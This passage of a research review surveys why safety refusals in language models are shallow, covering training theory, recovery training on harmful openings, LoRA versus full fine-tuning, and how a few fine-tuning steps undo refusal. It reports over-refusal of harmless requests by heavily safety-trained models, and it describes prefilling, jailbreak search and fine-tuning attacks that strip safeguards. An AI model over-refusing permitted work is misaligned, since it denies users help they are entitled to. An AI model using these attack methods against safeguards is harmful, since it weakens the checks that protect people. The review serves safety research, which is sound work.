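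This count doesn't clearly measure unfinished training. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does, and training has already made those tokens less likely. The count is also highest at the start of the reply, where training supposedly worked best. The comparison used the base version of Llama 3.1 and the chat version of Llama 3, so part of the difference may also come from the change of release.

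A related formula has a similar flaw. Bach and colleagues describe how errors build up along a reply by summing the KL divergence from the base model at each earlier position, weighted by that position's influence on the current token. But safety training is supposed to make the model diverge from its base, so a strong refusal at the first token would count as a large error.

Their best evidence is the decoding experiment described earlier, in which exaggerating the late differences restored refusal. "Undertrained" is a fair description of that result, but the experiment doesn't show why training changed the later predictions so little. Signal decay, near-certain predictions or a lack of suitable examples would explain it equally well.

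### When the opening decides the reward

Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For RLHF, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the gradient at each position directly from the reward. Young's model of safety training minimizes

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL(π ‖ π_base)

where Harm(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for the complete reply, and λ sets how much harm counts relative to staying close to the base model.

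Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. It starts at the model's average harm and ends at the score of the actual reply. Young proves that position t contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

The second term in the covariance is the direction the weights would have to move to make the chosen token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero, and training does not favor one token over another. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position at which a token can still change the expected harm. The gradient is exactly zero at every later position.

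A graded version covers replies whose harmfulness is mostly, but not completely, settled early. The harm information Iₜ is the average squared change in expected harm at position t. Its sum over all positions equals the variance of the harm score. The gradient at position t is at most proportional to √Iₜ. After training converges, the KL divergence from the base model at that position is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ for small λ.

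The invented model used earlier to explain token depth illustrates this. Before safety training, it opens compliantly with probability 0.6, and after a compliant opening it continues harmfully with probability 0.9. If we treat the opening as a single choice and assume that a refusal opening never leads to harm, the expected harm is 0.54 before the opening, 0.9 after a compliant opening, and 0 after a refusal.

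| | Compliant openings at 0.6 | Compliant openings at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance of harm | 0.248 | 0.0009 |
| Part due to the opening | 0.194 | 0.0008 |
| Part due to the rest of the reply | 0.054 | 0.00009 |

At first, the opening accounts for 78% of the harm information. By the time shallow training has reduced compliant openings to one in a thousand, the harm information in the rest of the reply has fallen 600-fold, even though the model would still continue a harmful opening 90% of the time. This quantifies a point Qi and colleagues made about RLHF, that as the model learns to open with a refusal, it loses nearly all its chances to learn what to do after a harmful opening.

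The reward model may shorten the horizon further. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the signal that distinguishes preferred from rejected replies in preference data is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data could judge a reply mainly by its opening, even if harmful content comes later.

Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. That follows only if the first tokens determine how harmful the reply will be. In the 2024 prefilling test, many replies still turned out harmless after 40 harmful tokens, so later tokens carry some information about whether the reply is harmful. Young's paper is also purely theoretical, and Young lists several gaps, including that the analysis treats one prompt at a time and describes where training ends up rather than how it gets there.

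Shared weights also complicate the result, because gradients from the opening change later predictions. Young allows for this in an appendix, but shows that beyond the horizon such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. A trained model should therefore differ from its base late in a reply without being more likely to return to refusing. Bach and colleagues' decoding result fits this prediction poorly, since the late differences they exaggerated favoured refusal. But they prefilled only four tokens, which may lie inside the horizon. A better test would prefill the same long harmful passages in a base model and its chat version, and compare how often each switches to refusing.

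### What learning rate and training length can change

None of these papers compares different learning rates or training lengths for safety training, so the consequences for settings are inferences from the theory.

In plain gradient descent, the update is the learning rate times the sum of the gradients from all positions. A higher learning rate enlarges every position's contribution by the same factor, so it can't by itself increase later tokens' share of the update. Batch size and LoRA rank don't distinguish between positions either.

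Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, analyse a simple case that shows what this means over time. They are interested in common and rare words, but the mathematics suits any loss made up of strongly and weakly weighted terms. If each term is a quadratic with its own weight in the model, the share of its starting error left after n steps is

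(1 − learning rate × weighting)ⁿ

Suppose one term has a weight of 1, another has a weight of 0.05, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 10 steps, the strong term has 0.1% of its error left and the weak term has 78%. The weak term needs about 100 steps to reduce its error to 8%. Doubling the learning rate halves that time, but much higher rates make the strong term unstable. By analogy, longer training can fit the later tokens, but mostly after it has fitted the early ones.

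In supervised fine-tuning, the balance shifts toward later tokens during the run, because 1 − p shrinks as a token becomes more likely. Once the first token reaches 0.95, its gradient is no larger than that of a later token at 0.95. In DPO, learning the opening weakens the signal on every token, because the weight on each pair of replies falls as the gap between them grows. With β at 0.1, the weight is half of β at the start but only about 2% of β once the refusal's log-probability has risen by 40 relative to the harmful reply's. In RLHF, the signal on later tokens fades as compliant openings become rarer (see the table above). Extra steps should therefore help later tokens more in supervised fine-tuning than in DPO or RLHF.

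Even there, they may not improve token depth as measured by prefilling. The later tokens of an ordinary refusal always follow a refusal opening. Longer training on them makes a model better at finishing refusals, but nothing in the loss directly teaches it to abandon a harmful answer. Teaching that directly would require training examples with harmful openings, whatever the learning rate.

A higher learning rate or a longer run could still change predictions late in a response indirectly, through the shared weights. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on only its least likely tokens, the probabilities of the most likely tokens changed more than when they trained on the most likely tokens themselves. Lyu and colleagues' bound allows more spillover as the learning rate times the number of steps grows. But neither result implies that the spillover will make refusal more likely.

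### Where Adam complicates this

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but Lyu and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments. Adam divides the average gradient m by √v, which *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving each weight its own effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε). Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the paper's pre-training runs on a small Llama model, these effective rates were roughly 100 to 10,000 times the best single rate for gradient descent.

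In Kunstner and colleagues' simple case, this rescaling nearly removes the disadvantage of weakly weighted terms, because each term has its own weight for Adam to rescale. When they trained a small GPT-2 model, gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on all of them. A rare word has its own row of weights in the model's output layer, but models such as Llama have no learned weights specific to the 200th position of a reply. Adam can therefore strengthen the late signal only to the extent that late tokens depend on weights that early tokens barely use. Where they use the same weights, the larger early gradients dominate both m and v. It isn't known how much the weights used by early and late tokens overlap in safety training.

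Adam also reduces its steps less than gradient descent does once the model has fitted the opening and the gradients shrink. Under gradient descent, the step shrinks in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides by √v, which also falls, though with a delay. At the usual default setting, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs. If a weight's gradient has size 1 for the first 10 steps of a 188-step run and 0.05 for the rest, always in the same direction, Adam still moves the weight by about a fifth of the learning rate per step at the end. Gradient descent would have cut the step to a twentieth of its original size. Adam should therefore make extra training more effective on later tokens than the simple theory suggests. A learning rate that declines to zero works against this, because it shrinks the updates when later tokens have the largest share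 of the gradient.

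## Do the settings of safety training change how far refusal reaches?

The clearest gains in token depth have come from changing the training data while keeping ordinary optimizer settings. Some researchers have varied the settings of safety training, mainly by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning or one epoch with several, but they did not measure token depth.

### Training on replies that start harmfully

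In their 2024 paper describing shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples, in which the reply starts to give a harmful answer and then abruptly switches to a refusal. In one example, the reply to a request for bomb-making instructions gives a first step and then continues "I cannot fulfill your request".

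Each example comes from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss is

−log π(r | x, h₍≤ₖ₎)

where k is the number of harmful tokens placed before the refusal. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to abandon a harmful answer without learning to write one.

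Qi and colleagues used only 256 such triples. They generated the refusals with the original chat model and the harmful answers with a jailbroken copy of it. To preserve the model's other abilities, they added 64 harmless instructions to every batch of 16 safety examples, with the original model's answers as targets. The safety examples had 20% of the weight in the loss.

The optimizer settings were unremarkable: AdamW with its default configuration, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 10 epochs over the safety data. That makes 160 steps, so no weight could move by much more than 0.0032, which is less than the limit for three epochs on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate and a batch size of 16. The effect on prefilling was nevertheless large:

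| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers. When the researchers tried a range of sampling settings, as in their earlier test, the ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. It fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request to make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. The model became slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

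Large gradients help explain why so little training was enough. After 50 tokens of a harmful answer, "I cannot" is very unlikely, so its tokens have gradients close to the maximum. Recovery examples put such unlikely tokens at random positions up to 100 tokens into the reply, not only at the start, so the same optimizer trains those positions strongly.

However, Qi and colleagues compared the retrained model with the original chat model, not with a copy trained for 10 more epochs on ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) makes this less likely. It compares DPO with and without harmful openings in the data, and the harmful openings made the model much more resistant to prefilling. Without them, models tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill got longer.

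The same experiments suggest that the choice of loss also matters. DPO protected less against prefilling than supervised training on safe answers. The paper attributes this to DPO's weakness at teaching safe responses, which fits with DPO's gradient fading once the model separates the preferred reply from the rejected one. Giving more weight to tokens where the reply turns from harm to refusal, such as "cannot", improved resistance further.

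*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines harmful openings with a change to the model's hidden states during training. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in these states. The method removes this direction at random, with probability p, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small p left the model undertrained against attacks, and a large p made it refuse too many harmless requests. So the strength of safety training can matter, though p controls the difficulty of the training task rather than how far the optimizer moves the weights.

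Recovery training probably has a limited reach, which may be about the distance covered in training. Qi and colleagues tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well within the range they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Their "Deep Alignment" comparison model, which appears to use the same kind of training, refused less reliably as the prefills got longer.

Other reported gains also come from changing what the model learns to write. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compares ordinary supervised safety training with a method meant to make the model internalize a safe role. For most of the base models tested, prefilling raised the ASR much less after the role-based training. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, the method cut the ASR under prefilling from 6.74% to 1.86%. Ma and colleagues also changed what the model writes,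 by adding assessment lines before each reply.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning?

Two studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning for safety training itself. Both mainly test whether a model can learn to refuse without losing other abilities, a loss some researchers call the "safety tax".

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained chat models that already refused many harmful requests. Their safety data was about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe reply. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three epochs. LoRA used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, an α of 16 and usually a rank of 8. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised training. WildJailbreak and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful prompts, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge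 test, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | SALAD-Bench ASR | MMLU score | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.30% | 24.62% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 0.02% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, safety and general data | 15.30% | 3.22% | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 0.24% | 53.49 | 45.6 |

LoRA gave nearly as much protection as full fine-tuning and barely lowered the other scores. Full fine-tuning lowered them partly through over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, rather than through lost knowledge. The fully fine-tuned model scored 9.34 on MMLU, well below the 25 expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to choose an option. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models trained with full fine-tuning frequently refused harmless instructions.

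The advantage was less clear in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the WildJailbreak ASR was 7.80% after LoRA and 0.05% after full fine-tuning, and the gap was about as large in a Mistral model. This may mean that LoRA simply applied weaker safety training. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have reached a similar compromise, but Mou and colleagues report only one learning rate for each method.

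The learning rates Mou and colleagues chose were at least reasonable, since the tenfold difference between them matches the ratio Thinking Machines found between the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In a footnote, they add that, in their experience, too high a rate in full fine-tuning tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting", while too low a rate in LoRA often makes learning slow. This is useful advice about general ability, but it doesn't show how the learning rate affects refusal, because they give no scores for the rates they rejected.

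The run with general data shows that more training doesn't necessarily make a model safer. It added 12,000 harmless examples to the 4,000 harmful ones, so at the same batch size it took four times as many steps as training on safety data alone. Mou and colleagues measured a larger total change in the weights, but the model ended up much less safe, so the content of the added data mattered more than the number of steps.

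LoRA also changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the model's hidden states less on harmless requests. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the weight changes. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight input directions on which the matrix acts most strongly with the eight on which the change to it acts most strongly. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that safety occupies a separate subspace that doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities.

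That conclusion is slightly overstated, because a large weight matrix normally acts on every input direction to some extent, so no change can avoid all of them. The measurement shows that LoRA's change avoids the strongest directions, which may still be enough to explain the smaller side effects.

LoRA rank mattered little. Very high ranks somewhat weakened the safety gain, and very low ranks reduced general performance slightly more. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rank 16 worked best.

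The tests measure "deeper" refusal as generalization from one set of jailbreak prompts to others. One benchmark includes prompts that ask the model to begin its reply with a given phrase, which is related to prefilling, but the results combine these with other attacks. The comparison doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning makes a model better at recovering from a harmful opening.

### Rank 1 in reasoning models

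*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested LoRA ranks as low as 1, the minimum. The experiments used open Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

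Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on two sets of harmful requests. On tests of mathematics, science and programming, the fully fine-tuned models did worse than the LoRA models, which mostly stayed close to the originals, though the 14-billion-weight LoRA model lost a little on programming, the Llama one lost a little on mathematics, and the smallest sometimes improved. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried higher ranks on the largest model, rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and mathematics, and nearly the best between safety and science.

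The choice of weights to train also mattered. Adapting only the matrix that expands the hidden state in each layer's feed-forward block worked as well as or better than adapting the whole block. Training 16 layers in the middle of the 48-layer model gave a better balance than training 16 early or late ones.

The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less convincing than the comparison of ranks, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, so it probably favours LoRA. LoRA also ran for 10 epochs and full fine-tuning for 5, and judging by the listed batch sizes, LoRA took four times as many steps in the two smaller models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman evaluated every epoch, which would have shown whether a shorter run of full fine-tuning did better, but not whether a lower learning rate would have helped.

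Their explanation for why a low rank is enough comes from a simplified linear model. Training starts from weights that solve a base task perfectly, such as reasoning, and then fits a second task, such as refusal. If the second task needs rank r_s and LoRA has a rank r at least that high, the damage to the base task is at most about

C × (r − r_s) / d

where C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and d is the number of directions over which the base task is spread. Suppose refusal needs one direction and LoRA has rank 8. If d is 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the bound on the damage is 6% of C. If d is 15.5, it is 45%. Unused rank does harm because training fills it with changes that suit the second task slightly and damage the first.

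The result describes weights after training has converged, so it doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of steps. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested its prediction that LoRA should do worse when the ability to preserve is simpler than reasoning. As predicted, LoRA failed to give a good balance in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without special reasoning training. But Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA in several larger chat models, so the cause may be the model's size or the settings rather than the type of ability.

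Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured only how often the model refused harmful requests. They didn't test jailbreaks, arguing that these need other defences, and they didn't prefill harmful answers. Because every training example starts with the same one-line thought, it would not be surprising if the training affected mainly the first few tokens of a response.

In their appendix, Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the programming tests originally began each reply with a sentence announcing a Python solution. They removed the sentence because it pushed the fully fine-tuned model, which would otherwise often refuse, into writing code. They suspect that the same opening explains the high programming scores an earlier paper had reported for such a model. If so, some of the "lost" ability was still there behind a refusal that a fixed opening could bypass. These requests were harmless, though, and refusals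 of harmful ones might be harder to bypass.

### More epochs

The most detailed evidence on training length comes from López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?* They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used LoRA at rank 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and an effective batch size of 8, and saved the model after each of 12 epochs. To measure transfer, they also tested the model on three general sets of harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and fraud.

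With about 40,000 refusals and no harmless examples, most of the effect appeared early:

| | Refuses political manipulation | Unsafe replies, general harm | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| After epoch 4 | 84.8% | 0.14% | 74.0% |
| After epoch 12 (mean of two seeds) | 83.6% | 0.21% | 70.0% |

The last column comes from XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words or topics that resemble harmful ones. Training on political refusals also increased refusal of other kinds of harmful requests, but López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate this from a general rise in refusal. A model that refuses about three quarters of these harmless requests would also refuse most harmful ones, whatever it had learned about harm.

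Training for 12 epochs instead of 4 made almost no difference. Over-refusal fell from 74% to 70%, but seeds differed by as much as 8 percentage points on this measure at some epochs. For unsafe replies, seeds differed by at most 2.3 points.

Training length mattered more when the data also contained harmless requests. The loss penalized any drift from the original model's predictions on these requests. In one run that added 5,000 harmless examples to the refusals, over-refusal fell from 25.2% after epoch 4 to 13.2% after epoch 12, but by then the model gave unsafe replies to 18.5% of the general harmful requests. Across 12 runs with this type of harmless data, the rate of unsafe replies varied by an average of 11 percentage points between epochs, compared with about half a point in runs with refusals only. Longer training often reduced over-refusal and increased unsafe replies, though not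 steadily in every run.

A likely reason is that the model learned the refusals quickly, and the harmless examples then supplied a growing share of the gradient. Further training would then have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, including its willingness to help with harmful requests. If that's right, the effect of more epochs on safety depends on which part of the data the model has yet to fit.

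These runs give limited evidence about training length, for two reasons. First, with 40,000 examples and a batch size of 8, the first saved model had already trained for about 5,000 steps, some 30 times as many as Qi and colleagues' whole recovery run. Any earlier stage in which refusal spread or deepened would not appear in the results. Second, the learning rate followed a single schedule over all 12 epochs and was still above 80% of its peak after the fourth. A separate four-epoch run, in which the rate fell to zero, might have produced a different result.

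Again, changing the data had the larger effect. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for facts and the other for propaganda. With four epochs of training, adding about 5,000 of the factual prompts cut refusals of such prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the propaganda prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Mou and colleagues also trained in stages, splitting the 15 types of jailbreak in their data into three groups and adding one group per round. With LoRA, the WildJailbreak ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%. Each round added new types of attack as well as more training, so these results don't show what more training alone would have done. Full supervised fine-tuning protected models better than full DPO in most cases, but it ran for three epochs and DPO for one, so the difference may not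 come from the loss alone.

### Stopping early and staying close to the original model

In reinforcement learning, developers can limit how much training changes a model by stopping early or raising the KL penalty. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Safety Instincts*, using an unusual reward. They had noticed that safety-trained models predict each next token with less uncertainty when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy averaged 0.48 per token for safe replies to jailbreaks and 1.16 for harmful ones.

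For each prompt, the model wrote several replies, and training rewarded those with the lowest average entropy, using no human labels. These were mostly refusals, so the model learned to refuse more often. Across 20 types of jailbreak, the Llama model's average attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 0.9%. The same training with random rewards left it at 14.8%, which is good evidence that the reward made the difference, rather than further training alone.

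When the weight β on the KL penalty was 0.0001, the model could move furthest from its starting point. The ASR fell to 0.3%, but the model lost 5.6 points on a general reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test. At 0.01, the penalty kept the model so close to the original that the ASR was still 6.4%. Values from 0.0005 to 0.005 gave a good balance between refusal and general ability. This is one of the few controlled tests of a numerical setting in safety training, and it suggests that letting the model move further can increase refusal but weaken its other abilities.

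The number of training steps involved a similar trade-off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics scores rose at first, then fell as the model grew more cautious and occasionally refused harmless questions. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest stopping at an intermediate step or adjusting the KL penalty.

These results measure how well refusal transfers to jailbreaks, not how many tokens into a reply it reaches. As in RLHF, the model seldom has to recover from a harmful opening during training, so averaging the reward over every token of a reply may do little to train refusal at later positions. The opening still seems to have mattered after training, because the most successful attack on the trained models was RandomSearch, which looks for additions to a prompt that make an agreeable opening more likely. It succeeded in 11% to 29% of attempts on the Qwen models.

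### The missing experiment

No known study varies the learning rate or length of safety training and measures token depth. There also seems to be no controlled measurement of how the learning rate affects the transfer of refusal to new kinds of request. This is the central gap in the evidence on safety training. Claims that a higher learning rate or a longer run makes refusal deeper are based on theory or on results about something else.

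The effect of safety-training settings is hard to test in a finished chat model, because most of its refusal behaviour comes from earlier training with settings the researcher didn't choose. Qi and colleagues could not repeat Llama-2's safety training with recovery examples because Meta hadn't published the full procedure, so they retrained the chat model instead.

A direct test would train several copies of a base model on the same refusals at different learning rates, and vary the number of steps separately. Researchers would then take copies that refuse plain harmful requests equally often and prefill each with 5, 20 and 100 harmful tokens. Matching the copies first matters because a higher learning rate could lower the headline ASR simply by making a refusal opening more likely. Researchers could also train another copy on recovery examples at an ordinary learning rate, to compare any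 difference after prefilling with the effect of the data.

López-Ávila and colleagues saved their models after every epoch. Testing those saved models with prefilled harmful answers would partly show whether training length changes how far refusal reaches, and would require no new training.

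## Why does a little further training undo refusal?

Safety training can take thousands of optimizer steps, yet later fine-tuning can remove most refusals in fewer than ten. There are two main explanations. One is that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the reply, and later fine-tuning changes those tokens most. The other is that refusal is sensitive to movement of the weights in a few directions, and later fine-tuning moves the weights in those directions.

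### The first tokens change fastest

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. Six steps, which can move any one weight by only about 0.00012, were enough to remove most refusals:

| Optimizer steps | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

They also measured the loss separately at each token position. At the start of training, the loss and its gradient were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. Within a few steps, the KL divergence from the original model was also largest on those tokens.

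Shallow safety training would explain why a little further training undoes refusal. It makes a harmful opening very unlikely, but once a harmful answer has begun, the rest is still fairly likely. Later fine-tuning therefore needs to do little more than make a few opening words likely again.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to write SQL database queries and, separately, to summarize dialogues from the Samsum dataset. The original model tends to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in these datasets often start directly with the answer. Their first tokens are therefore unlikely under the model and again have the largest gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also change how the model begins its replies to harmful requests.

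The timing fits this suggestion. On the SQL data, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first 10 steps, about 90% of its total increase, and had reached only 14.9% after more than 600 steps. On Samsum, the ASR was 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

If later fine-tuning removes refusal mainly by changing the first tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a different loss for each token:

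−(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log[π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)] )

Here π_aligned is the model before later fine-tuning, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss restrains position t. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ log[π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)] )

At the first step the two models are identical, so each token's weight is 1 and the restraint has no effect. As a token becomes more likely than it was at the start, its weight falls towards zero, and a larger βₜ makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that.

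They compared this setting with one that applies the same restraint at every position. The "obedient identity" data in the table trains the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to open its answers agreeably.

| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Mainly first five tokens | β = 0.1 everywhere | β = 0.5 everywhere | β = 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
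| Obedient identity, ASR | 79.5% | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| SQL, ASR | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| School mathematics, accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

When the restraint applied equally to every token, a weak one barely protected refusal against the harmful examples, and a strong one preserved refusal but kept the model from learning mathematics. Restraining mainly the first five tokens preserved most of the refusal and most of the model's ability to learn mathematics.

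This is good evidence that the opening of an answer matters, since restraining the first five tokens blocked an attack that trains on whole answers. But moderate restraint at every position worked nearly as well, with an attack success rate of 7.2% on the harmful examples and slightly worse performance on mathematics. Restraining the first tokens is therefore efficient, but it isn't the only approach that works.

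The method improves durability but not token depth. A model that keeps its refusal openings this way would presumably still continue a harmful answer that someone else had started.

### Ten steps of warm-up

The restrained runs also used a learning-rate warm-up over the first 10 steps, and Qi and colleagues tested how much it contributed:

| Later fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Restrained loss | Restrained loss, warm-up |
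|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The paper concludes that most of the improvement comes from the loss and that warm-up makes it more consistent. This fits the results on harmful examples. But on harmless data, warm-up alone did about as well as the full method, and on Samsum the restrained loss had no effect without warm-up. If the runs with equal restraint also used warm-up, the warm-up would explain why even β = 0.1 seemed to protect the model on SQL.

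The warm-up result is hard to explain by how far the weights moved. Warm-up removed about five steps' worth of movement from a run of more than 600, which lowered the maximum distance the weights could move by less than 1%. Yet the ASR fell from 15.4% to 3.3%, a much larger change than the 1.4-point standard deviation across three runs without warm-up. So how the first few steps are taken matters a great deal.

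Adam's first steps may be part of the reason. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and corrects them for having started at zero. At the first step, m/√v is therefore 1 or −1 for almost every weight with a nonzero gradient. Each of those weights moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny and comes mostly from noise in a single batch. Warm-up keeps these steps short until the averages cover more data.

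The large gradients on the first tokens probably affect the direction of the early steps more than their length. Qi and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data to excessively large gradient steps, but they used AdamW, whose step length depends little on the size of the gradient.

### A basin in weight space

The explanation by geometry starts from a different experiment. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions, with no training at all. They scaled each random direction d to the size of the weights in each layer, then measured the ASR of models with weights

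θ + αd

for a range of values of α. The ASR stayed low while α was small, then rose almost as abruptly as a step. They call the flat region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge tests behaved differently, peaking at the original weights and falling gradually on either side.

Peng and colleagues compared models by averaging the safety margin over α from −0.5 to 0.5. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B, another open model, scored 73. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, attack success rates on AdvBench were 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate, as expected, but a four-point gap between two models is weak evidence that a wide basin protects against fine-tuning.

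Peng and colleagues also plotted Llama-2 leaving the basin when they trained it on 100 harmful examples, and staying inside when they added 100 safe examples. For the harmful run, they placed each saved model along the line from the original weights to the final ones. The final model was already known to be unsafe, so the path had to leave the safe region somewhere. The plot shows the loss of refusal but doesn't explain why fine-tuning leaves the basin so quickly.

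A little further training seems to undo refusal mainly because of the direction in which it moves the weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B and found an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003. Fine-tuning can do far more damage while moving the weights less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the chat version of this model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. No weight could move by much more than 0.00125, but the attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The two papers use different requests and scoring, though those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

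*AsFT* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry. It defines an alignment direction from the weights of an unaligned model to those of its aligned version. Llama-2 stayed safe when its weights were moved over a wide range along this direction, but the safe range was much narrower along harmful directions perpendicular to it. A basin can therefore be wide in almost every random direction and still have a nearby edge in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

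### A 40-fold difference in movement

Guo and colleagues' training settings show how small a weight change can undo refusal. They gave two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights of both models on harmless data. Each stage ran for five epochs with a batch size of 20.

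| | Safety training | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 100 |
| Steps | 2,500 | 25 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ceiling on the movement of one weight | 0.05 | 0.00125 |

The ceiling for safety training is 40 times higher than for the later training, though the true ratio is probably smaller because gradients from different batches increasingly cancel once a model refuses reliably. Yet after the 25 later steps, the attack success rate still rose from 0% to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen.

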